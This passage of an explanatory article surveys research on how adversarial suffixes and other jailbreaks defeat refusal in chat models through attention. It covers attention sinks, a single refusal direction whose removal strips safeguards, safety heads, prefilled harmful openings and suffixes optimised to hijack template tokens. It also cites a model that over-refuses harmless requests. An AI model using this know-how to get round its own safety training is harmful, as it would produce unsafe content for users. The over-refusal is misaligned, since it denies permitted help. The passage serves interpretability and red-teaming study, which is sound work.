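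From the second layer on, the query at the last position also depends on information that earlier heads copied there, including some from the suffix. Suppose this changes the query in the worked head from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 4, 0), and the suffix tokens score so low in this head that their weight is negligible. The first token then scores 2 and the other three score 0. The instruction's weight drops to 9.6% and the push towards refusing drops to 0.19, even though the suffix receives almost no attention in this head.

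The instruction's weight can also rise after tokens are added. If the query became (4, 4, 0, 0), the instruction's score would double to 6, and its weight would rise to 86% even with an extra token that scores 0. So the rule that added tokens can only lower old weights applies to one head with fixed scores, and it does not predict whether weights will rise or fall in a model's middle layers.

Other heads may also carry the same information. If a second head has the same scores and values as the first, except that it gives the added token a score of −2 instead of 4, it still pushes towards refusing with a strength of 0.88. The added token then reduces the two heads' combined push from 1.76 to 1.20, a loss of about a third, whereas the first head alone loses nearly two thirds.

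Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive a limit on how strongly one token can influence a later one through a whole model. For every path through the layers from the earlier token to the later one, they add up the attention weights across the heads at each step and multiply the results along the path. The sum over all paths, multiplied by a constant for the model, is the most that a small change in the earlier token can alter the later one. The limit ignores any changes in the attention weights themselves. Because it counts every path, it shows why blocking the direct link from the safety instruction to the last position need not cut off the instruction's influence.

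### Suffixes and prefixes

Because of the causal mask, a suffix can't change the vectors at any earlier position, including their keys and values, in any layer. Everything the model has computed about the request by the end of the request is therefore still there. The suffix can change only what later positions take in, which are the suffix itself, the closing template tokens and the reply.

The suffix tokens can also attend to the request. From the second layer on, their keys and values may contain information copied from the request, and a template token that puts most of its attention weight on the suffix may receive some of that information indirectly.

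A prefix, or text placed before the request, can change the keys and values of every token after it, beginning in the second layer. A story placed before a harmful question can therefore change the vectors that represent the question, but the same story placed after it cannot. Neither placement changes the vectors that represent the system prompt, which normally comes before anything the user writes. The system prompt can affect how the model represents the user's whole message, including any suffix.

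Barbero and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that models with a causal mask are more sensitive to tokens near the start of a sequence. An early token has more positions after it that can pass on its information. This gives the system prompt an advantage that does not appear in a single head's attention weights, although it may not be enough to keep the model refusing.

Each token of the reply also takes some of the attention weight when the model computes later tokens. Once a model starts to comply, it attends to more and more of its own compliant text, which leaves less weight for the system prompt, the request and the suffix.

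### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, the low-information tokens that draw very large weights, occur normally in models that nobody is attacking. Researchers at MIT came across them in 2023 while trying to make models handle very long conversations. To save memory, they kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the models began writing nonsense as soon as the first few tokens were dropped, even though these were often just a start marker or a common word. When the researchers kept the first four tokens permanently, the models stayed stable over 4 million tokens.

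Suppose the first token in the worked head again has the key (5, 0, 0, 0), with a score of 5, a value of zero and 83.1% of the weight. Removing it subtracts 148 from the softmax denominator of 179, so every other weight becomes nearly six times as large. The push towards refusing rises from 0.15 to 0.91. In a real model, the same may happen in hundreds of heads at once.

Softmax favours attention sinks because its weights must sum to one, so a head cannot ignore every token. If no key matches the query and all scores are about equal, the head writes roughly the average of all the values, which is noise for the rest of the model. To write almost nothing, it has to put nearly all its weight on a token whose value is close to zero.

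Ran-Milo proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve one task, in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The tokens' values must carry their content so that the model can compute the average at the trigger. At all other positions the weights still add up to 1, so a one-layer softmax model can get close to zero only by giving almost all its weight to the first token, which has no content. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. A version that replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and does not force the weights to add up to 1, solves the task without a sink.

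The task is artificial, but heads in real models behave similarly. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that gives a large weight to an apostrophe when one has just appeared. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector was the shortest they measured, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

### How sinks form in training

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters to find out when attention sinks appear. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention weight on average. Under their standard settings, sinks emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps out of 20,000 and then became more pronounced. With much less training data, sinks did not appear.

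The sink on the first token has little to do with that token's meaning. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The figure was nearly the same in the chat version, so fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and refuse requests had not removed the sinks. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training sequence, the sink moved to that position. They also trained a model in which each head had an extra learned key with a value of zero. The sink formed on this key instead of the first token, and the model predicted text as well as one without the key.

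A token can be an attention sink without having a long key. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's keys were shorter than those of other tokens, but it received more attention because its keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries. Query-key normalisation alone would therefore not remove this kind of sink.

Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer transforms it in the same way whatever comes later. This helps to explain its role. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that in seven Llama and Qwen models at least 98% of tokens in the vocabulary developed extreme internal values when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can behave like the first token because, in the early layers, they attend mostly to themselves.

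### The link to extreme activations

Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. They are a few entries in the residual stream, at the tokens that tend to become sinks, that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they arise abruptly within a single layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the first token's attention weight and the length of its vector both jump around the second layer, and it interprets the long vector as the trigger for the sink.

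Sun and colleagues trace how this could work. One or two early feed-forward layers produce the extreme values, and the residual stream carries them forward. Layer normalisation then scales the vector down to a standard length, which leaves the few extreme entries large and the rest close to zero. The resulting vector is nearly the same in every conversation, so a head can learn to map it to a key that matches most queries.

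Their experiments also show that models can form sinks without extreme activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch, 46% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was about 3,800. Adding a second normalisation at the end of each attention or feed-forward step cut the largest activation to 520 and left sinks in 45% of heads. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately cut it to 153, and the share of heads with sinks rose to 61%. Sinks and extreme activations do occur together in Llama 2, but in these models an extreme activation is only one common way of making a sink.

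### Whether sinks serve a purpose

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer blends information across positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become hard to tell apart. Heads that attend to a sink do little blending. To test this, they changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model when they removed the start marker.

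If this is right, larger models should need more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the first token received more than 80% of the weight in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on sequences of different lengths. Those trained on longer sequences formed more sinks, and those trained on only 128 tokens at a time had almost none.

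Sun and colleagues interpret the effect of length differently. Maximum length made little difference in their models, with sinks in 42% of heads at 256 tokens and 46% at 4,096. But when they trained a model to predict only tokens that came after a long stretch of text, the share fell sharply, in one case to 1%. They conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words by letting them ignore distant ones. The two groups trained models of very different sizes, about 120 million and 7 billion parameters, and varied length in different ways, so neither result refutes the other.

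Under both explanations, the sink reduces a head's effect, which a model can also do by other means. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current position. The first token's average share of the weight fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the gated models predicted text slightly better than those without gates. Sun and colleagues got a similar result with their own models when the gate depended on the current text, but a fixed gate for each head left the sinks in place.

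Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the effect of gating in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, but their four models had only about a million parameters each, so their result is weak evidence against the larger experiments. Switching heads off therefore seems useful, and sinks are how ordinary softmax models learn to do it. Ran-Milo's proof is consistent with this, since it covers softmax attention but not models with gates.

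OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a built-in outlet of this kind. MIT HAN Lab describes it as one learned number per head that enters the softmax alongside the scores. This number adds to the denominator but has no value vector, like the zero-value token in the worked example.

### Sinks and added tokens together

A sink reduces the attention an added token can take. With the sink in place, the instruction has 11.2% of the weight in the worked head. Adding the token with score 4 multiplies the old weights by 0.77, compared with 0.36 without the sink, because the sink makes Z_old much larger. The instruction's weight falls only to 8.6%, and the added token receives 23.4%, less than half of what it would get without the sink. If the added token's value is zero, the push towards refusing drops from 0.15 to 0.12.

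The sink does not prevent an added token from reversing the push. If the added token's value is (−1, 0), the push becomes −0.12. The two sides still cancel at about c = −0.5, because a token with a value of zero enlarges the denominator for every token and adds nothing to either side. The sink therefore affects the size of the push but not its sign, which depends only on the tokens with nonzero values. The same arithmetic applies to a sink that an adversarial suffix induces.

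## Where a model computes its refusal

Before researchers can say what an attack on attention would have to disrupt, they have to find the activity that causes a refusal, the attention heads that produce that activity, and the token positions where it forms.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this activity in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the request. For each layer and each of these positions, they computed:

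direction = average vector on harmful requests − average vector on harmless requests

Averaging smooths out the topic and wording of individual requests, and subtracting removes whatever both groups share, such as the chat template. The result still includes any other differences between the groups, so the calculation alone doesn't show that the direction is related to refusal.

The calculation gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 further requests of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least. They then removed or added this direction while the models answered new requests. To remove it, they subtracted the part of each vector that lies along the direction, in every layer and at every position. To add it, they added the full difference to the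 vectors in the layer it came from.

Suppose the vectors have two entries and average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The direction is then (2, 0). Removing it from a harmful request's vector of (2.8, 0.5) gives (0, 0.5). Adding it to a harmless request's vector of (1.1, 0.7) gives (3.1, 0.7), which is close to the harmful average.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a collection called JailbreakBench. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and write replies that Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, marked as unsafe. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results suggest that the direction helps cause refusal, because changing a direction that was only correlated with refusal should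 not have affected how often the models refused.

Removing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, whose questions about misinformation and conspiracies are close to topics that models refuse.

Safety instructions in the system prompt can still restrain Llama 2 after it has lost the direction. On 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, Llama 2 7B without the direction complied 79.9% of the time with no system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default prompt, which contains safety instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the default prompt cut the rate from 62.9% to 4.4%. Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, complied at about the same rate with and without that prompt. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the content of the prompts does not fully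 explain the difference between the two families.

They describe their work as proof that such a direction exists, but warn that its meaning is unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only as a consequence. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that, in four models, requests whose vectors line up less with the direction are easier to jailbreak with a suffix.

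### One direction or several

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal. A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts, so it holds infinitely many.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, of tasks the model cannot do and of unclear requests. The directions differ, though those for safety and content policy resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect of increasing refusals of every sort, including refusals of harmless requests. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. The paper attributes this pattern to a core of internal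 features that all refusals share, plus features specific to each kind that shape its style.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, drew a different distinction, between recognising that a request is harmful and deciding to refuse it. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each layer, they computed one average vector for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to each of the model's mistakes, meaning the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused.

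At the last token of the request, the model's representations of harmful requests it accepted mostly lay near the harmful average. At the last template token, they lay near the average for accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse, lying near the harmless average at the first position and near the average for refused requests at the second. The model therefore seems to represent harm at the end of the request and the decision to refuse at the end of the template.

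To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, so "No" meant the model considered it harmless. When they pushed a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the request, the model tended to answer "Yes". When they pushed it along the refusal direction, the model still answered "No". The different answers suggest that the two directions represent different things.

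A low reading on the refusal direction means the model is unlikely to refuse, but the model may still have recognised the harm.

### Locating the heads

Once researchers have a refusal direction, they can look for the attention heads that write it. Arditi and colleagues ranked heads by the dot product of each head's output at the last position with the direction. They did this only in Qwen 1.8B and examined the top eight. The ranking measures only what a head writes directly, so it misses a head that matters only because later heads use its output. Yin and colleagues traced the direction back through earlier heads, which can pick up some of these indirect effects. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, they kept only heads whose readings on harmful and benign requests overlapped by less than half.

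Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled heads one at a time and measured how much the model's prediction of the next token changed. They worked with Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 heads, and Vicuna-7b, another chat model built on Llama 2. Their score for a head on a harmful request is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities:

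score = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability with the head disabled. The score is zero if disabling the head doesn't change these probabilities. Because the intact model almost always refuses, Zhou and colleagues interpret a high score as a shift away from refusing. Disabling a head could also produce a high score by garbling the output, so they checked by having the model write out its replies.

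Researchers disabled attention heads in two ways. One, called flattening, shrinks the query or key matrix almost to zero. All attention scores become nearly equal, so the head gives about the same weight to every token up to the current one. The other shrinks the value matrix, which leaves the attention weights unchanged but reduces the head's output almost to zero.

Flattening the highest-scoring head for each request raised the average rate at which Llama-2-7b-chat answered harmful requests from 4% to 64%, and Vicuna's from 27% to 55%. These heads could differ between requests, so Zhou and colleagues also scored heads across whole sets of requests by how much disabling them changed the main patterns of activity in the last layer. They built groups by repeatedly adding the head that changed these patterns most. With three heads flattened, the Llama model answered 72% of harmful requests.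 Larger groups produced lower rates because the model started to write nonsense, which the judge did not count as answers.

With heads chosen for a whole set of requests, flattening raised the Llama model's rate of harmful answers by an average of 68 percentage points on one set and 63 on another, while shrinking the values raised it by 2 points and 0. With heads chosen for each request, shrinking raised it by 22 and 30 points, but flattening still raised it more. The ten heads that mattered most under one method were mostly different from the ten under the other.

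Flattening the attention weights in the worked example gives each of the head's four tokens a weight of 25%. The output changes from (0.88, 0.09) to (0.50, 0.25), and more of it comes from the ordinary word. In a conversation of a thousand tokens, the instruction and the request would get 0.1% each, and the head would write little more than the average of all the tokens' values. If the head's values shrink to zero instead, it writes (0, 0), and other heads that carry the same signal may make up for the loss.

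Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they pick out the harmful content of a request, and attribute the weak effect of shrinking to redundancy in the model. This fits the hijacking claim well, since both concern where a head attends. But the averaged output of a flattened head may disturb later layers, so some of the damage could come from that unusual output rather than from missing evidence of harm. Flattening also changes the head at every position, including those in the system prompt and the request, which an added suffix cannot affect.

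The heads that matter seem to exist before safety training. Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat share many of them, even though different teams fine-tuned the two models. Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention matrices with those of the pretrained Llama 2 model, and the chat model remained nearly as safe. Pretraining may therefore produce heads that detect harmful content, and fine-tuning may then connect them to refusal, mostly by changing other parts of the model.

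A list of safety heads depends on how researchers compile it. *ASGuard* (2025) reruns the method of Zhou and colleagues and finds relevant heads scattered through early and late layers. But it counts every head with a score above zero, so this result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that most heads have a negligible effect when disabled alone. Their method also tended to miss heads that became active only under attacks that rephrase requests in the past tense.

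### Why the last template tokens matter

To test how much refusal depends on the closing template tokens, Zhao and colleagues left them out, so the models began their replies directly after the user's words.

| Model | Refused with closing template tokens | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The models received the same request in both cases, so the template tokens contribute something to refusing. However, Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases. A model that continued the user's text instead of answering would count as not refusing, so the table may overstate the drop in refusals. All three models still refused more than half of the requests, so part of the decision does not need the template tokens.

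In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call this dependence template-anchored safety alignment. They found it in a range of chat models and argue that it makes the models easier to jailbreak, because the decision to refuse relies too heavily on information gathered in one small region.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that the tokens that open the assistant's turn can bring out a safety signal anywhere in a conversation. When researchers inserted these tokens again partway through a reply, the model's activity there separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its activity at the last word of the reply. The separation improved as the reply got longer. Inserting even one of these tokens worked far better than inserting a line break, so the effect depends on what the model learned to associate with the tokens in training, not just on the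 extra position.

The exact position varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth-to-last in Llama-3.1-8B.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) seems to contradict the emphasis on templates. It finds that replacing one template with another barely changes how a model's layers separate malicious from normal questions, and concludes that refusal depends only on the content of the request. But the experiment does not test the model without a template or measure how often it refuses. A model could distinguish harmful requests equally well under any template and still rely on the template tokens to refuse them.

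### The first tokens of the reply

Safety training also seems to act mostly on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested models on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 judging the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They then gave these openings to the original Llama 2 model, which has had no safety training. It produced harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests with no opening, 16.4% when its reply began with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned from ordinary text that such an apology rarely leads to instructions. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only its first few words.

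To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each token. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

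Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model writes. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the same shortcut. A long enough opening leaves few likely continuations, so a model that predicts text well will continue as it began, and training can change the whole reply by changing only the opening. The theory assumes that the opening almost determines what follows, which is truer of computer code than of ordinary prose, where the same thought can continue in many different words.

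Some interfaces let a user write the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Researchers use this to test how deep safety training goes. When Qi and colleagues began replies with part of a harmful answer, the chat models' share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as that part grew longer. The causal mask prevents the supplied text from changing the vectors at the template tokens, including any refusal signal there. But the model computes its next token at the end of the supplied text, so the signal can affect the reply only if attention carries it to later positions.

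This weakness depends on how the model was trained. In an earlier version of the paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer stops partway and turns into a refusal. When the opening of its reply was written for it, the model produced harmful replies 42% to 57% of the time before this training, depending on the length of the opening, and 3% to 5% of the time afterwards. The success rate of adversarial suffixes on the same 330 requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. This smaller drop suggests that suffixes don't work only by getting the model to start with the wrong words.

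*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer method that introduces training material in stages. Averaged over three models, this method suppressed unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th positions of a reply about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The models trained in stages were also more robust when someone else had written the start of the reply.

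Commercial services still face the problem. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It warns about services that let users write the start of the model's reply. The three safest of the 32 were models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

### The route that attention provides

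The closing template tokens can hold evidence of harm only if attention heads copy it there. In Qwen 1.8B, the eight heads that Arditi and colleagues found to write most strongly along the refusal direction normally attend to the request. If the model encodes harmfulness at the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues found, a head can copy much of the evidence from that one position.

An adversarial suffix could disrupt this transfer by weakening or counteracting the heads' outputs, and it would probably have to affect several heads. But if safety training acts mainly on the start of the reply, the disruption only has to last until the model has generated a few compliant tokens.

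## What experiments show adversarial suffixes do to attention

If a suffix works by disrupting the information that the closing template tokens receive, preventing those tokens from attending to the suffix should restore the refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight chat model from Google. Two other groups have measured how much attention weight a request loses during an attack, and whether suffix tokens become attention sinks.

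### Cutting the link from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues used 300 runs of GCG to make 1,200 suffixes and tried each one on 741 harmful requests, for about 889,000 combinations. They kept intermediate suffixes as well as finished ones, so the collection ranges from suffixes that hardly ever work to ones that work on many requests not used in the search.

They then applied attention knockout to successful jailbreaks, setting the attention score between two chosen tokens to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The remaining tokens divide the blocked token's weight in proportion to the weights they already have. In the worked example, knocking out an added token with a score of 4 and a value of zero raises the safety instruction's weight from 23.4% back to 64.4%, and the push towards refusing from 0.32 back to 0.88.

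When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the links from the suffix to the closing template tokens, nearly all the successful jailbreaks turned into refusals.

The design of the transformer almost guarantees this result for the first token of the reply. A suffix can't change the vectors of the system prompt or the request, which come before it. If the template tokens can't attend to the suffix in any layer, their vectors are the same as they would be for the bare request, apart from the effect of the shift in position. A model that refuses the bare request will therefore start by refusing.

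The knockout covered only the template tokens, so the tokens of the reply could still attend to the suffix directly. A suffix might therefore have worked mainly by steering the reply as the model wrote it. To check, Ben-Tov and colleagues also began the reply for the model and then blocked the same links to the template tokens. Most of the jailbreaks still turned into refusals, even though the reply had already started and the model could attend to the suffix at every step.

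In this second result, supplying an agreeable opening such as "Sure" mostly did not make the suffix unnecessary in Gemma2-2B. Later positions evidently keep using information from the template tokens, and the model needs the suffix's influence on those tokens to stay compliant. Qi and colleagues had found that chat models often continue a harmful answer once someone has written its opening, which suggests that the opening words decide most of what follows. The two findings are compatible, because Qi and colleagues tested other models and supplied part of a harmful answer, which has a stronger effect than a few agreeable words.

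### Copying a jailbreak into a run that failed

A knockout can show that a route is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching on 300 matched pairs of runs, each with one successful and one failed jailbreak. They copied the activations at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one and let the model write its reply. The failed run became a jailbreak in most pairs.

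Part of this result also follows from the experiment's design. The model computes its first reply token at the last template token, so copying enough of the activity there will also copy the first word of the reply. But the model computes every later token at a new position, where it attends to the whole conversation, including the suffix that failed. If compliance needed constant support from a successful suffix, patched runs would tend to begin agreeably and then refuse, like the mixed replies that Ben-Tov and colleagues had already put in a separate category. Since most of the patched runs became jailbreaks, activity at a few positions just before the reply seems to account for most of the effect.

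One likely reason some pairs did not flip is that part of a suffix's effect travels by other routes, which would also explain the few jailbreaks that survived the knockout when the reply had already been started. Another is that the copied activity fits badly into a run with a different context. This is a common problem with patching, and it would make the route look weaker than it is.

### Measuring how far the suffix dominates

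Neither test shows how much of the template tokens' activity comes from the suffix. To measure this, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined dominance, which uses contributions instead of attention weights. For a given layer, they add up the suffix tokens' contributions to a template token across all heads, then take the dot product of that sum with the vector the layer builds at the template token. Dominance is high when the suffix's contributions are large and point in the same direction as that vector.

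This is close to the share of output that Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculate for single tokens, and the example head shows why a token's share can differ so much from its weight. If the added token has a score of 4, it takes 63.6% of the weight. With a value of zero, its share of the output is 0%. With a value of (−1, 0), its share is 199% and it dominates the head's output, although the attention weights are the same in both cases. A share can exceed 100% because other tokens can pull the output the opposite way. Here the instruction and the request together have a share of −100%, and the ordinary word has the remaining 1%.

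GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, which is the kind of comparison needed to support the claim about attention. But this figure is an average, and it does not by itself explain why a model that nearly always refuses would stop refusing.

### Stronger hijackers work on more requests

The 1,200 suffixes differ greatly in universality, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that those with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. The correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, late in the network, and 0.62 in a Qwen2.5 model. Squaring these figures shows that dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in universality in the first model and 38% in the second. Most of the variation therefore comes from other factors, or from aspects of hijacking that dominance does not measure.

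The suffixes are not all independent, because several can come from successive stages of the same run. The evidence is therefore slightly weaker than 1,200 independent data points would be. If only the 300 runs counted as independent, a correlation of 0.55 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.62.

The worked head suggests one reason why suffixes that dominate attention more also work on more requests. An added token with a score of 4 and a value of (−1, 0) changes the push towards refusing from 0.88 to −0.32. If the head picks out the request more strongly, giving it a score of 4 instead of 2, the same added token leaves a push of 0.15, which still favours refusing. With an added token that scores 5, the push becomes −0.67 for the first request and −0.33 for the second. A weak hijacker succeeds only when the evidence of harm is also weak, so a stronger one can override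 requests that the model recognises more clearly as harmful.

A correlation across suffixes can also arise if both properties depend on something else, such as how long the search ran. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the search to directly reward capturing the template tokens, universality on Gemma2 rose from 11% to 21%. This is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the property they had measured and universality changed with it. It is still weaker than an intervention inside the model, because a search with a different goal finds different suffixes, which may differ from the old ones in other ways.

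### How much weight the request keeps

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, approached the question from the request's side. They wanted to know what happens, as an attack proceeds, to the attention that the model gives to the words stating the harmful request. They looked at the last token of the input and added up the weights that each head gives to those words. They then divided this total by what the same head gives to the same words when nothing has been added to the request:

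attention rate = weight on the request with the added text / weight on the request alone

A rate of 1 means the request has kept all its attention weight in that head, and a rate of 0.5 means it has lost half. Dividing in this way makes heads comparable. If the request loses half its weight, the rate is 0.5 both in a head that gives the bare request 40% of its attention and in one that gives it 2%.

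Their main experiment ran GCG on 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with their attack. They used chat models from four families, Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared the attention rates at the beginning and end of each search. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the beginning, with the suffix not yet optimised, to about 0.3 at the end. The other three models also showed a clear drop.

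The starting rate of about 0.8 presumably reflects some ordinary dilution. Hu and colleagues kept the number of suffix tokens constant, so the further fall to 0.3 must come from something about the particular tokens, not from length.

We can estimate the size of the change from the softmax formula. Suppose the scores of the original tokens stay fixed in some head. At a rate of 0.8, the suffix holds 20% of the attention weight, so its sum of e^(score) is a quarter of the original tokens' sum. At 0.3, the suffix holds 70%, and its sum is 2.3 times theirs. For the rate to fall from 0.8 to 0.3, the suffix's sum has to grow about ninefold. The attacker could do this by raising every suffix token's score by about 2.2, or by using about nine times as many suffix tokens with the same scores as before.

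That calculation assumes that the weight went to the suffix, but the attention rate does not measure where it went. The suffix could also have changed the query at the last position so that it no longer matched the request. The lost weight might then have gone to the first token of the sequence or to the template.

The median is also hard to interpret for safety. It counts every head equally, but Zhou and colleagues found that disabling any one of most heads barely affects whether a model refuses. A median of 0.3 means that the request lost at least 70% of its weight in half the heads, but those may not include the heads that matter for refusing. A head that puts less weight on the request's words may still get information about them through the full stop after the request or the template tokens.

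### Slipping in other kinds of jailbreak

Most jailbreaks do not have a separable suffix that improves step by step, so Hu and colleagues studied other attacks by taking finished jailbreak prompts and replacing a random portion of the text around the request with the placeholder "x". They masked 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 0% of this text, ranging from a request surrounded only by filler to the full jailbreak, and tested each level on the same four models.

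The prompts came from GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking. AutoDAN puts text on both sides of the request. Many-shot jailbreaking puts a long invented conversation history before the request and nothing after it. For all three attacks, as less of the text was masked, the success rate rose and the attention rate fell.

In the many-shot attack, the history comes before the request, so unlike a suffix, it can change the request's own keys. The request could then lose weight because its keys match the query less well, even if nothing else in the input has a high score. So although several kinds of attack lower the same ratio, they may do so in different ways.

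Masking a jailbreak with filler, such as a repeated "x", roughly controls for length, but ordinary prose of the same length would probably draw more attention than the filler does. To test whether a jailbreak draws more attention than harmless text, an experiment would have to compare it with harmless text, such as a polite request to format the answer as a list.

Hu and colleagues describe models losing attention to the request and "ultimately causing a jailbreak". Their measurements mostly show that the two occur together. As a search runs, the suffix's tokens, the vectors at the template, the probable first words of the reply, and the weight on the request all change at once. Masking also changes more than attention, since removing words from a jailbreak removes their meaning too. The steady relationship across five levels makes coincidence unlikely, but the loss of attention could still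 be a by-product rather than a cause.

One defence changes attention directly by making the weights on the user's message more concentrated, and it makes jailbreaks less successful. The paper proposing it gives two possible explanations. The attention could settle on the request, so the model recognises the harm, or on the surrounding text, so the model loses track of the request and fails to give a useful answer. In the second case, the defence would work by worsening the loss of attention to the request, so its success doesn't confirm that this loss causes jailbreaks.

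### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks. A suffix that created a new sink just before the reply would take a large share of the attention weight in many heads, which fits the drop in weight on the request that Hu and colleagues measured.

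Strengthening the influence of these sinks raised the attack's success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. The researchers found this relationship in several models and for several suffix attacks.

These percentages are relative changes. The largest gain, 276%, multiplied the success rate by 3.76, so a suffix that worked on 10% of requests would work on about 38%. The actual starting rate must have been at most 27%, since the result can't exceed 100%. The largest reduction would take a rate of 50% down to 8%. Changes in the other settings tested were smaller.

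Amplifying and attenuating the sinks is still informative because it changes their strength while the attacker's text stays the same, whereas a correlation across suffixes compares texts that differ in every token. The same suffix becomes more effective when its sinks are amplified and less effective when they are attenuated. If the sinks were only a by-product, attenuating them should have had little effect, apart from any general damage to the model's ability to write.

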